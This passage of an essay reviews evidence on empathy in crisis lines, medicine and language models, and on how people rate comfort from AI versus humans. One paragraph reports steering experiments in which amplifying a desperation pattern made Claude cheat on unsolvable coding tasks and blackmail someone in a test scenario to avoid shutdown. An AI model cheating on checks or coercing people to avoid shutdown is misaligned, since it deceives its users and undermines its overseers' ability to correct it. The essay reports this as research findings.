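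These callers also rated their counsellors on three scales: connection, including empathising, listening and making the caller feel welcome; working together on problems; and safety, such as discussing suicide openly and finding ways to stay safe. Callers who gave higher scores on any of these scales were more likely to feel that the call had helped them a lot and had done a lot to prevent suicide, and less likely to have suicidal thoughts afterwards. Each extra point for connection went with 24% lower odds of renewed suicidal thoughts, and each extra point for problem-solving or safety with 13% lower odds.

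This doesn't show that connection matters most. Gould and colleagues grouped the connection scores into four levels and the other scores into eight, so one point on the connection scale represents a larger difference. They also analysed each scale separately, although counsellors who scored well on one tended to score well on the others. A warm counsellor who also made a good safety plan would score well on every scale, so we can't tell which part helped.

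The sample leaves out some of the people who matter most, because counsellors did not invite callers who needed emergency services and callers who had died could not be interviewed. Hoffberg and colleagues judged 80% of the studies in their review to be at high risk of bias, often for similar reasons. Callers may also be grateful for a conversation that did not change their risk of suicide. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* cites research by Mishara's team in which suicidal urgency fell during the conversation in only 16% of people, stayed the same in 76% and rose in 8%.

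### Counsellors who can only type

Counsellors on text lines have bodies that feel, but they never see or hear the texter, so their results give some idea of how much a helper can do without seeing or hearing the person.

In *Crisis text-line interventions* (2022), Gould, Pisani and colleagues analysed 85,877 surveys that people completed after texting Crisis Text Line, a volunteer service in the United States. Nearly 90% found the conversation helpful, and almost half of the suicidal texters said they were less suicidal by the end. Texters with severe depression, anxiety or isolation were less likely to report a good result. The ratings come only from people who filled in a survey, and those who left the conversation halfway through are unlikely to have done so.

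People may still feel less helped when they can't hear the counsellor's voice. The share who felt helped was nearly 98% in the telephone study, about 90% for Crisis Text Line and 67% for suicidal users of the Lifeline's online chat. But the gap between text and chat, which are both typed, is larger than the gap between text and telephone. Gould and colleagues point out that the services reach different people and that the researchers collected the ratings differently, so we can't work out from these figures how much hearing a voice helps. They do show that many people feel helped by a stranger they never hear or see.

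On a text line, a counsellor's feelings can reach the texter only through what the counsellor types and when. Crisis Text Line's *Spotlight on Genuine Concern in Text-based Crisis Conversations* reports that texters were more likely to perceive genuine concern when counsellors matched their message length, speed, formality and emotional intensity. Stanford News' *Stanford research could improve counseling on crisis help lines* reports that more successful counsellors check that they have understood, personalise their messages and draw out people who say little. Anyone can learn these habits, even someone who feels nothing for the texter. But they may be much easier to learn for someone who cares, and a texter who feels looked after may feel that way partly because they believe a person is there. Text lines staffed by people can't separate the effects of the habits, the caring and the belief,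 because every counsellor on them is human.

Stock replies seem to be the weak point of text services. Young adults with suicidal thoughts who have used these services value the privacy and the time to edit what they write, but complain that many of the answers are too general.

### Doctors who no longer flinch

If good care required doctors to share a patient's pain at the time, experience should not make them share it less. Yawei Cheng and colleagues (2007) scanned the brains of doctors who practised acupuncture and people with no such experience while they watched needles going into a mouth, hand or foot. The anterior insula and other pain-related regions responded in the inexperienced viewers but not in the doctors. The doctors showed more activity in frontal regions that help to control emotion, and they rated the needles as less painful. Their lower ratings may have been accurate, since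 acupuncture needles are thin and usually hurt very little.

Jean Decety and colleagues (2010) recorded electrical activity in the brain to see when doctors and people without medical training respond to the sight of someone being pricked by a needle or touched with a cotton bud. In people without training, the responses to the two sights differed after about a tenth of a second. The doctors' responses did not differ, either then or later. The timing suggests that doctors hardly begin to feel a pang, rather than feeling one and then suppressing it. Decety's team thinks this frees attention for helping the patient. That is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how well the doctors treated anybody.

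These doctors may have needed the feeling to learn, like the nurse who once scalded her hand. The scans are therefore evidence only against the idea that a doctor must feel the patient's pain while treating it.

Doctors have long debated how emotionally distant they should be from patients. In 1963 the sociologist Renée Fox and the psychiatrist Harold Lief used "detached concern" to describe the attitude medical students learn, which is to care about patients without becoming emotionally involved. Bloom recommends a similar attitude when he argues for compassion over empathy. Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and philosopher who later wrote with Montemayor about machines, argued against detachment in *From Detached Concern to Empathy* (2001). She thinks a doctor's emotional response directs attention to what matters to the patient, and that a detached doctor misses it.

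Halpern describes a woman with diabetes who refused dialysis after she lost a leg and her husband rejected her. Her doctors respected the refusal and she died. Halpern believes they had absorbed her hopelessness without noticing, and so never asked whether her view of the future might change. Shared feeling did harm here, as it could to a friend who is reassured by the calm in the message about the dog. Halpern recommends that doctors be curious about the feeling and check it against what the patient says. *Evolving Scope of Clinical Empathy in the Current Era of Medical Practice* gives similar advice, because the associations that emotions suggest are often wrong.

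Defenders of detachment still want doctors to be concerned about their patients, and Halpern doesn't want doctors to be overwhelmed. The two sides disagree about whether a doctor who feels little will still notice what a patient leaves unsaid. Halpern's case illustrates her view, but one death can't show how often detachment leads doctors to miss something.

### Compassion without distress

Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and colleagues (2014) tested whether people can care about suffering without sharing it. They showed women films of people in distress, before and after two kinds of training. After the women practised sharing other people's feelings, the films upset them more and activity increased in the anterior insula and midcingulate cortex. The women then practised compassion, mainly by directing warmth and good wishes towards other people. Their negative feelings fell back, their positive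 feelings rose, and the activity shifted to regions associated with reward and affection. Susanne Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer (2011) found that people who had practised compassion helped strangers in a computer game more than people who had practised a memory technique did.

The participants were not clinicians, and helping in a computer game requires little sacrifice. But because these are training experiments, they support a causal claim that scans of kidney donors cannot. People can become more concerned and less distressed at the same time. The result doesn't remove feeling from premise 2 altogether, since this kind of compassion is warm and people report feeling it.

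Crisis line work can distress the helper. In a survey of 80 volunteers reported in *Impact of Crisis Line Volunteering on Mental Wellbeing and the Associated Factors*, stress averaged 30 out of 100 before a shift and 50 during its most stressful call. Stress was higher when calls were more urgent. In *Supporting Traumatic Grief*, many helpers on a line for bereaved people said they needed some emotional distance from what they heard, even as they used empathy to tune in to the caller.

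It is less clear whether empathy itself wears people out. *Empathy Is a Protective Factor of Burnout in Physicians* argues that it protects doctors from burnout, while *Walking a fine line* says that burnout erodes doctors' empathy and that too much empathy can bring on compassion fatigue. These claims are compatible if "empathy" means understanding and concern when it protects doctors, and shared distress when it tires them. Empathy could also be associated with low burnout because exhausted doctors stop caring.

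### Which steps empathy seems to help

Empathy seems to help most at the last of the five steps, when the person has to accept the help. In the calls that Mishara's observers monitored, fewer callers hung up on helpers who showed empathy and respect. Some of the Australian men interviewed for *Put your personality into the call* said they had ended a call without getting support because no authentic connection formed early on.

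*Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016) examined 491 calls from people whom counsellors judged to be at imminent risk of suicide. Counsellors got the caller to cooperate in staying safe on 76.4% of these calls, and were more likely to do so when the caller was more engaged with them. They sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation on 24.6% of them. A counsellor can do this without the caller feeling understood, but needs to judge the danger, know where the caller is and have a rule for when to override a refusal.

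Empathy helps with noticing mainly by getting people to talk. According to research cited in *Empathy Is a Protective Factor of Burnout in Physicians*, the hints that Montemayor and colleagues describe are often postures and gestures, and patients reveal more to a doctor who responds with posture and gesture too. People who only type can't exchange these signals, and people on the telephone mostly can't either. *Patterns of Signs That Telephone Crisis Support Workers Associate with Suicide Risk* reports that telephone workers often depend on callers to put suicidal thoughts into words, which some people in acute danger may be unable to do. A direct question is then the best way to find out, and the monitored calls suggest that helpers ask it more reliably when they follow rules than when they rely on good intentions.

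These studies provide little evidence that empathy improves judgements of severity. They are also poorly suited to testing whether empathy moves people to help, because all the participants were already at work. A counsellor at the end of a night shift may keep going out of concern or professional pride, or because they know a supervisor is listening.

None of this shows that the helper must feel anything. *Walking a fine line* describes two ways in which doctors produce the empathy that patients see. In "deep acting" they work themselves into the feeling, as a method actor does, and in "surface acting" they show empathy without feeling it. The outcome studies rarely distinguish the two. Patients might eventually notice surface acting, particularly in therapy that lasts for months, but a crisis call may be too short for the caller to notice.

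## What language models learn about pain and emotion from text

Even a doctor who only acts sympathetic knows from her own life what pain and fear are like, but a language model has to learn whatever it knows about them from its training data, which is mostly text. If text can convey that knowledge, it might partly substitute for bodily feeling, at least in noticing danger and judging how serious it is.

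### The octopus and the bear

The computational linguists Bender and Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system cannot learn what words mean from words alone. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and typing to each other over an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

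The octopus handles small talk well because a reply only has to fit what came before. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A may well accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. When a bear later chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, the octopus cannot help.

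Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is something a speaker might use it to communicate. Understanding is working out i from e. The octopus has only encountered the expressions. In the message about the sister and the dog, the few words (e) are cheerful, but the sender may mean them as a goodbye (i).

The octopus in the thought experiment resembles the chatbot that critics fear, since it is convincing in idle conversation and useless in an emergency. It fails because it lacks grounding, the link between words and the things or sensations they stand for. Lack of feeling isn't the cause, since a real octopus has a body and very probably feels pain. In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, Trott thinks language models come close to fitting the standard description of the symbol grounding problem, because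 they "define" each symbol by the other symbols that appear near it.

Bender and Koller also gave A's plea to GPT-2, a language model of the time. It generated the reply, "You're not going to get away with this!" With a longer prompt, it generated advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. It also failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly in five attempts, and Bender and Koller argued that no pure language model could do such sums.

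Current chatbots do the sum easily. Asked about the bear, they typically tell the user not to run, to back away slowly while looking as large as possible, and to fight back or play dead depending on the kind of bear. This observation comes from ordinary use, not a controlled test. Park rangers give much the same advice in print, so chatbots could have learned it from text, whereas the octopus had only two people's chat to learn from.

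Better answers don't settle the argument about meaning. *To Dissect an Octopus* points out that the test was meant as an illustration, not a diagnostic. Bender and Koller could say that a modern chatbot is the same octopus with far more text to learn from, and that A still supplies the meaning when she reads its advice. They may be right, but premise 3 is about whether A survives, and she does.

They also anticipated the reply that the octopus would succeed with enough text. They wrote that people keep forming new intentions about a changing world, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and answers. This assumes that a system that doesn't grasp meaning can only memorise, but it might instead learn patterns general enough to cover messages it has never seen. Their concern applies best to an emergency unlike any described in print.

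Their argument also applies only to systems that learn purely by predicting text. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from pairs of sentences that people have labeled to show how one relates to the other. Chatbots now commonly learn from images and human feedback too, so the argument no longer fits them exactly.

### Colours, tastes and the inside of the body

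Researchers can measure how much a model has learned about the senses. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) gave GPT models pairs of colours written as web codes (#FF0000 is red) and asked them to rate how similar the colours were from 0 to 1. They did the same for pitch, loudness, consonants, tastes and instrument sounds, then compared the models' average ratings with people's. The correlations reached 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for instruments. The consonant result is stronger than it appears, because people's own ratings of consonants had a reliability of only 0.46.

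The models may have made some of these judgments by arithmetic. A web colour code gives the amounts of red, green and blue, so a model can tell that two codes are close without knowing how colours look. But the models also judged notes an octave apart to be especially alike, as Western listeners do, which closeness in frequency would not explain. They could have learned this from books about music, and the tests were meant to show what models can learn from text. None of the six tests involved touch or pain. The closest equivalent for pain would be to ask models how a burn compares with a kidney stone. Danziger's patients have never felt either, but they rated pain normally when he described it in words.

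People born blind learn about colour largely through language, much as language models learn about pain. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to be the same colour, and two cars to differ, and they gave similar explanations. The blind participants had learned how colour works from conversation better than they had learned the colours of particular objects. A language model has probably read that bananas are yellow more often than any person has heard it.

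Blind people have other senses, though, and Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) note in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* that touch and internal sensations overlap with visual knowledge. Their study compared four models with people on about 4,442 words. The models answered the same questions as human volunteers, such as how arousing a word is, or how much a person experiences a flower by smelling it or by moving their torso.

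Xu and colleagues then tested whether a model agreed with a person as closely as a second person would. In 16 of 28 comparisons on emotion, vividness and similar qualities, they found no evidence that the model fell short. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement, and all six involved GPT-4.

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, compared GPT-4's ratings of words with people's. The correlation was above 0.90 for how good or bad a word is, but 0.58 for how much it involves the foot or leg. On interoception, awareness of sensations inside the body, GPT-4 agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with one another.

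This result counts against premise 1. If judgements of good and bad come from the body, a system without one should be worst at them, but they were among the things these models did best. Xu and colleagues caution that the label "non-sensorimotor" reflects how they sorted the questions, and that emotion may still depend on bodily states in people. That is compatible with the result, because the models could learn from the great deal that people have written about what they learned was bad by feeling it. When answering a person with crushing chest pain, knowing how bad that is matters more than knowing which words involve the leg.

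Training on images may have helped. GPT-4, which was trained partly on images, improved on GPT-3.5 most on the qualities most closely tied to vision, and the 2025 study also found closer agreement on such qualities in models with visual training. But the models compared also differ in many other ways. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage was no larger for colour than for pitch or taste, and attributed it to richer text.

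All these studies may overstate how closely the models match people, because some of the human ratings were already public and could be in the training data. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) used simple word statistics instead of large language models partly for this reason. Leaked ratings would not easily explain the gap that Xu and colleagues found, since the human ratings for smell and movement were public too. Models may also exaggerate. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), GPT-4o rated words as involving touch, hearing and internal sensations more strongly than people did.

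### Knowing when asked

Listeners in a crisis aren't asked for ratings, so what models bring up in open-ended answers is also relevant. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested this in *The Grounding Gap*. They asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four kinds: the senses and movement, emotions and internal states, social life, and mere association with other words. For each noun, they then compared the models' mix of answers with people's.

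The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, while the expected correlation between two groups of people was about 0.97. The models gave more word associations than people did and far fewer emotions and internal states. They resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably closer to people.

The result was quite different when Chlapanis and colleagues asked models directly how strongly 751 nouns relate to emotion, touch, morality and eleven other qualities. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and the best reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people. So the models have much of the information but don't use it as people do unless they are asked for it directly.

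The result gives some support to the worry, raised by Elliot's case, that a chatbot could list the warning signs of suicide and still miss them in conversation. But listing properties of "justice" is very different from answering a distressed person, and a chatbot that gives an odd list could still respond well to a message.

### Emotion tests and a questionnaire

Most tests of emotional understanding use direct questions about what somebody feels. Katja Schlegel and colleagues (2025) gave six language models five standard tests in which the test-taker reads about a situation and picks what the person probably feels or the best thing to do. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people. ChatGPT also wrote new questions for the tests that were about as hard for people as the originals.

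*Heartificial Intelligence* used one test of this kind and found a smaller lead, with GPT-4o at 80% and psychology students at 71%. On another test, about white lies, bluffs and misunderstandings, three models got full marks. The best human group there was British eight-year-olds, so the result doesn't show that the models beat adults. The models were less consistent with photographs of faces. GPT-4o named every sad face correctly but only half the frightened ones, compared with 67% for students. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right about 40% of the time overall. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may read faces better.

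The same paper's finding of low affective empathy is based on the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, in which people rate how often statements about their own feelings are true of them. Psychology students scored about 44.5, while GPT-4o scored 14. Five of the smaller or older systems scored zero.

The models' scores of zero are suspicious because half the statements on this questionnaire describe coldness, such as not being disturbed by other people's misfortunes, and denying them earns points. Someone who ticked "never" throughout would score 32 out of 64. A person could score zero only by denying every warm feeling and claiming every cold one. It seems more likely that the models said they were programs without feelings, or gave other answers that earned no points.

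Even a plausible score might not measure anything. When a person fills in the questionnaire, we assume they have feelings to report and some access to them. Researchers can check the answers against the person's behavior, though Vachon's small correlations show that the two can be only loosely related. A model's answers depend on what people have written about themselves and on how its developers trained it to talk about itself. If a company trained its model to deny having feelings, the score would fall, and if a user told it to play a devoted nurse, the score would rise. Neither change would show what, if anything, the model feels, so a low score is not evidence that the model lacks affective empathy.

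### Finding emotions inside a model

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its descriptions of itself. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers. *From Encoding to Generation* searched for emotions in these lists in a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The researchers fed it 400 short descriptions of situations for each of ten emotions and recorded its activity. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the emotion from the numbers.

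The best probe was right 63.6% of the time on unseen descriptions, compared with 10% for guessing. A program that used only which words appeared was right 54.6% of the time, so much of the information was in the vocabulary. The probe was no better than this program at distinguishing "afraid" from "terrified". Those words differ mainly in degree, which a listener has to judge in a crisis, although people might not agree on it either.

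The researchers then calculated a direction for each emotion by taking the model's average activity for descriptions of that emotion and subtracting its average over all ten emotions. They used these directions to measure how closely users' messages and the model's replies matched the user's emotion. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the messages averaged 0.239 and the replies 0.125. The largest drops were for "furious" and "angry", while replies to grateful users matched gratitude more closely than the users' messages had.

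A calm answer may be what a frightened person needs, but a model that drifts towards cheerfulness whatever the user says could respond too lightly to something serious. Nobody rated the replies, so the study doesn't show which happened. The researchers also changed nothing inside the model, so they could not show that the emotion patterns affected its answers.

To test that, researchers steer the model. While it is writing, they add a multiple of the direction d to its internal activity h, giving h + αd, where α sets the strength, and see whether the output changes. Chlapanis and colleagues did something similar with Google's Gemma models. They found internal features that tracked qualities such as "sensorimotor" and "social", and strengthening those features made the model list more properties of that kind.

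Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked for such patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found internal representations of emotion concepts (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). Anthropic's summary of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), suggests that because training pushes a model to act as a human-like character, it may be natural for the model to develop machinery that imitates parts of human psychology.

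The patterns respond to how dangerous a user's situation is, as well as to words for feelings. In one example, as the user reports taking larger and larger doses of a painkiller, the pattern for fear grows stronger and the one for calm weakens. Anthropic also reports that a "loving" pattern became active after a user wrote, "Everything is just terrible right now," and before Claude began its sympathetic reply.

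Steering Claude by strengthening patterns for positive emotions changed which options it preferred. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made it more likely to cheat on programming tasks it could not solve, and to blackmail someone in a test scenario to avoid being shut down. So these patterns influence the model's behavior as well as reflecting the text it has read, and that influence can be harmful, much as personal distress can lead a person to escape instead of help. The researchers induced the desperation artificially, so the experiment doesn't show that a desperate user would have the same effect. The work also comes from the company that sells the model, and it would be good for other laboratories to repeat it.

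### Trading points against pain

Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues (2024) tested whether the idea of pain alone can change a model's choices. They told several models to score as many points as possible in a simple game, then added that the highest-scoring option would cause the model pain. In other versions, they said a lower-scoring option would give it pleasure. They also varied the stated intensity of the pain or pleasure.

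Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two other models gave up points in at least one version of the game, but only once the stated pain or pleasure passed a certain level. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain and tended to choose points over pleasure. These differences suggest that the choices depend on how each developer trained its model rather than on how language models in general treat pain.

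The experiment resembles ones on animals. Hermit crabs given small electric shocks inside their shells are less likely to leave if the shell is a kind they prefer, which some researchers take as evidence that they weigh pain against other needs. The model, however, receives no shock and is only told in text that it will be in pain. Its training text includes many accounts of people who gave something up to avoid pain, so it could make a human-like choice by continuing the story in the usual way.

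The result is still relevant to Hume's view that a being with knowledge and no passions would do nothing. The models were instructed to score points, but a sentence about pain made some of them disobey. Whatever produced that choice played part of the motivating role that Hume gave to passion. However, Keeling's team tested only pain that the model was supposed to feel, and a system that avoids its own imaginary pain may do nothing about a user's real pain.

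### What a feeling would add

A representation can guide behaviour without being a feeling. A satnav represents a traffic jam and changes the route because of it, but feels nothing about the jam. Steering experiments show that Claude's emotion patterns also affect its behaviour, but not that desperation is unpleasant for Claude. Functionalists would disagree with Bekkers and Ciaunica about whether it could be, but both sides could accept the same experimental results.

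An accurate representation of distress seems to be enough for noticing it and judging its severity, provided that the representation becomes active without a prompt. Language models' knowledge of what is bad for people looks good enough for many emergencies. The main doubts are whether they use that knowledge when nobody asks, and whether they can tell fear from terror.

To be moved to help, a system needs something that changes what it does. The steering experiments show that an internal pattern can do this in a system that learned mainly from text, so the claim that only a bodily feeling could do it now looks hard to defend. The example of the trained volunteer also showed that acting doesn't require feeling. But the experiments don't show that Claude's patterns reliably favour the user's welfare, particularly when the user argues against it.

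A feeling could still matter at the last step, when the person has to accept the help, for the reasons Perry gives. The patterns found in language models so far are not good evidence that the models have feelings.

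## How people rate comfort from AI and from humans

People react to both the words of a comforting message and their beliefs about who sent it. These two influences are hard to separate when people write to each other. Language models make this easier because researchers can show similar text to two groups and tell only one that a machine wrote it. Such experiments are relevant to the last of the five steps, accepting help, and test Perry's claim that knowing the source lowers a message's value.

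### Doctors and ChatGPT

In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) randomly selected 195 questions that doctors had answered on a public online forum and put them to ChatGPT. Health professionals then compared the answers without knowing who had written which. In 585 evaluations, they preferred ChatGPT's answer 78.6% of the time, according to the blog Healthcare Economist. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

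More than half of ChatGPT's answers therefore fell short of that rating too, and the gap is wide partly because the doctors scored so low. They were writing to strangers on a forum, and their answers were shorter. Van Duijn and colleagues reported a preference for longer replies, so length alone could explain some of the difference.

Later studies mostly agree with this one. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 comparisons from 2023 and 2024. Howick (2025), a member of the team, writes in *AI is beating doctors at empathy* that raters found the AI more empathic in 13 of them. The Prompt Index's *Are AI Chatbots More Empathetic Than Doctors?* gives the pooled advantage for versions of ChatGPT as 0.87 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), or about two points on a ten-point scale. If both sets of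 ratings follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply would score higher than a randomly chosen clinician's about 73% of the time.

That is a large effect on how readers judge a piece of writing. The trials of empathy training that Howick pooled earlier measured patients' symptoms and found a much smaller effect, so we can't infer from the larger effect that ChatGPT's patients would recover better. The comparisons also used written replies, which leave out most of what a good doctor does at a bedside.

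### Comparison with trained crisis responders

Busy doctors are a weak comparison for AI, since nobody selected them for their skill at comforting people. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) used a stronger one. The researchers wrote ten short first-person accounts of experiences, five happy and five unhappy, and collected replies from GPT-4 and from people. In the first two experiments, the human replies came from the five of ten online recruits whom research staff judged most compassionate. In the other two, they came from five trained volunteers at the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto, who take calls from people in crisis.

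Across the four experiments, 556 other people read the replies in pairs, one from a human and one from GPT-4. They rated how compassionate each reply was from 1 to 5 and said which dealt better with the experience.

Judges rated GPT-4 higher in all four experiments, and its lead was larger for unhappy experiences than for happy ones. In the comparison with crisis responders, 247 judges gave GPT-4 an average of 4.08 and the responders 3.47. The gap was 0.83 points among judges who did not know who had written each reply and 0.38 among those who did. Judges who knew the source also preferred GPT-4's reply less often, 62% of the time compared with 74% for those who did not.

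In the last experiment, all 58 judges knew whether a person or GPT-4 had written each reply, and they rated understanding, validation and caring separately. GPT-4 scored higher by 0.51 standard deviations on understanding, 0.59 on validation and 1.02 on caring. Judges could rate a machine's reply highly on caring because the questions were about whether the reply expressed empathy and offered support or comfort, which it can do whether or not its author cares.

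The crisis responders were at a disadvantage because they were trained for the telephone, where they could use their tone of voice, pause, or ask a question and wait for the answer. In this experiment, they could write only one reply, to a fictional person. Their replies scored no higher than those of the untrained writers in the earlier experiments. The more likely reason seems to be that the task didn't call for the skills crisis training develops, such as judging danger and agreeing on a plan, though the training may simply do little for compassion.

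High scores on these scales may not predict recovery well either. Replies scored higher on understanding partly for paraphrasing what the person had said, and Elliott found that paraphrasing alone does little to help therapists' clients.

Defenders of chatbots can reply that they shouldn't be compared with a rested, expert listener who has unlimited time, because few people have access to one. "AI doesn't get tired," Ovsyannikova says in the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders*. Many people now also seek help by typing, so comparing written replies is a fair test for a text line, though a poor one for a hospital ward.

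Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, has an explanation for the high ratings that does not require the machine to feel anything. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* reports his comparison with a livestock fair in 1906, where hundreds of people guessed a cow's weight. The average came very close to the truth because errors in different directions cancelled out. A language model has learned from a vast number of people's attempts to console one another, and Thornton thinks its replies, which he calls "a synthesis of human empathy", similarly lose the clumsiness of any one person.

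If Thornton is right, a text-trained system has a substitute for feeling that it got from people who had feelings. Premise 1 would then be partly true as a historical claim, but his account would still count against premise 3. It also suggests that averaging should work well for a broken engagement, which millions of people have written about, and less well when the usual consoling words are wrong.

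### What happens when people know

Judges who don't know the source of a reply probably assume that a person wrote it, so blind ratings measure how well a chatbot would do if it deceived people into thinking it was human. For a chatbot that is honest about being one, the relevant ratings come from people who know that a chatbot wrote the reply.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated the effect of a reply's words from the effect of what people were told about its source. According to Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants wrote about a complex situation they were dealing with and received a reply from a person or an AI. The experimenters told some of them the wrong source. The participants then rated the reply themselves, so the objection that outside judges are not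 the people who need comforting does not apply.

AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed an AI had replied. With accurate labels, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and Ovsyannikova and colleagues report that people felt equally heard by either source. The human writers in this study were untrained, so matching them is a lower standard than matching a good counsellor.

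*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants in which an AI wrote all the replies and only the label, human or AI, changed. People who thought a human had replied found the message more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading it. This held across different reply lengths, delays and language models. Participants also rated supposedly human replies lower if they suspected that the person had used AI to write them.

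People rate a reply moderately lower when they believe an AI wrote it. The difference was 0.34 standard deviations in the first of these studies, according to Zhao (2025), who repeated the study in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*. Participants described a recent emotional experience, waited a minute while an AI or another participant supposedly wrote to them, and then rated the reply. Zhao used a different model, analysed answers from 272 people and found a larger difference of 0.47 standard deviations. The replication was a student project without peer review, and it gives two inconsistent sets of average ratings. In both sets, people who believed an AI had replied still rated the empathy in its message above 8 out of 10.

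The penalty for the AI label depends on what the message offers. Rubin's team had the AI write some replies that emphasised understanding, some that emphasised sharing the feeling, and some that emphasised caring about the person and wanting to help. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that the label made almost no difference to ratings of the replies that emphasised understanding. People rated the other two kinds as more empathic when they thought a human had written them. Zhao found much the same pattern when participants rated the three aspects of a single reply.

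People seem willing to believe that a machine understands them, but less willing to believe that it feels with them or cares. This supports part of what Perry says, and she is on Rubin's research team. It also suggests that labeling a reply as AI or human would matter less to someone who wants to know whether a chest pain needs an ambulance than to someone who wants to be cared about.

Doubts about whether AI can feel can't be the whole explanation, however. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, the AI label lowered ratings of the advice's empathy by 0.27 standard deviations and its reliability by 0.28, but did not affect how easy the advice was to understand. Advice can be reliable even if its source can't share a patient's pain, so some of the penalty looks like a general distrust of machines. In an emergency, this distrust could be the more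 dangerous problem, because people may be less likely to call for help when told to by a chatbot they think is unreliable than by one they find cold.

People rated advice labelled as the joint work of a doctor and an AI no higher than advice labelled as AI alone. This is discouraging for services that want counsellors to draft messages with a language model. The Association for Psychological Science describes a study in which supporters on a mental health platform wrote more empathic messages when an AI gave them suggestions. But if readers suspect that a counsellor used AI, they might rate the message lower despite its better wording.

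### Waiting for a person

Rubin's team also let people choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a reply from a human after a wait of varying length. Many chose to wait, and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* says that participants were willing to wait days or even weeks. They expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and leave them less lonely. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious.

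Some people chose to wait just for a human to read what they had written, without replying. A chatbot cannot satisfy that wish by wording its replies better. This fits the argument in the Hastings Center essay that people want recognition from another conscious being. But anyone prepared to wait a week for an answer does not have an urgent problem, so the experiment is weak evidence of what the same people would choose if they were afraid of what they might do before morning. Only a minority in the experiment cared about speed, but in that situation it could matter more than anything else.

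Wenger and colleagues found a weaker preference for humans when there was no long wait. In their first study, 152 people imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. Each time, they chose a reply from one of two accurately labeled decks, "HUMAN" or "AI". They chose the human deck 57.1% of the time. In two further studies, with nearly 200 students each, participants chose it 57.8% and 62.1% of the time.

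In the fourth study, the researchers asked 148 participants to describe six experiences of their own for which they would like empathy, and to say for each whether they wanted it from a human or an AI. Participants chose a human 58.4% of the time, though about a quarter of them chose the AI for most of their experiences. The researchers then sent most participants two replies, one to an experience for which they had chosen a human and one to an experience for which they had chosen the AI.

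In all four studies people rated the AI's replies higher, even though they preferred to choose humans. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". On a seven-point scale, the difference in ratings was 0.89 in the first study, where undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies. It fell to about 0.2 in the third, which used the better human replies from Ovsyannikova's experiments, including some from the crisis responders. In the fourth it was 0.26, both for how empathic the reply was and for how much it made people feel heard.

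People chose which troubles to take to which source, and this may explain some of the apparent paradox. If they took the more painful ones to humans, the human writers had the harder job and might have received lower ratings even if they wrote equally well. People who always chose the same source could not compare the two. Yin's experiment avoided both problems by using random assignment, and in it an openly labelled AI had no advantage.

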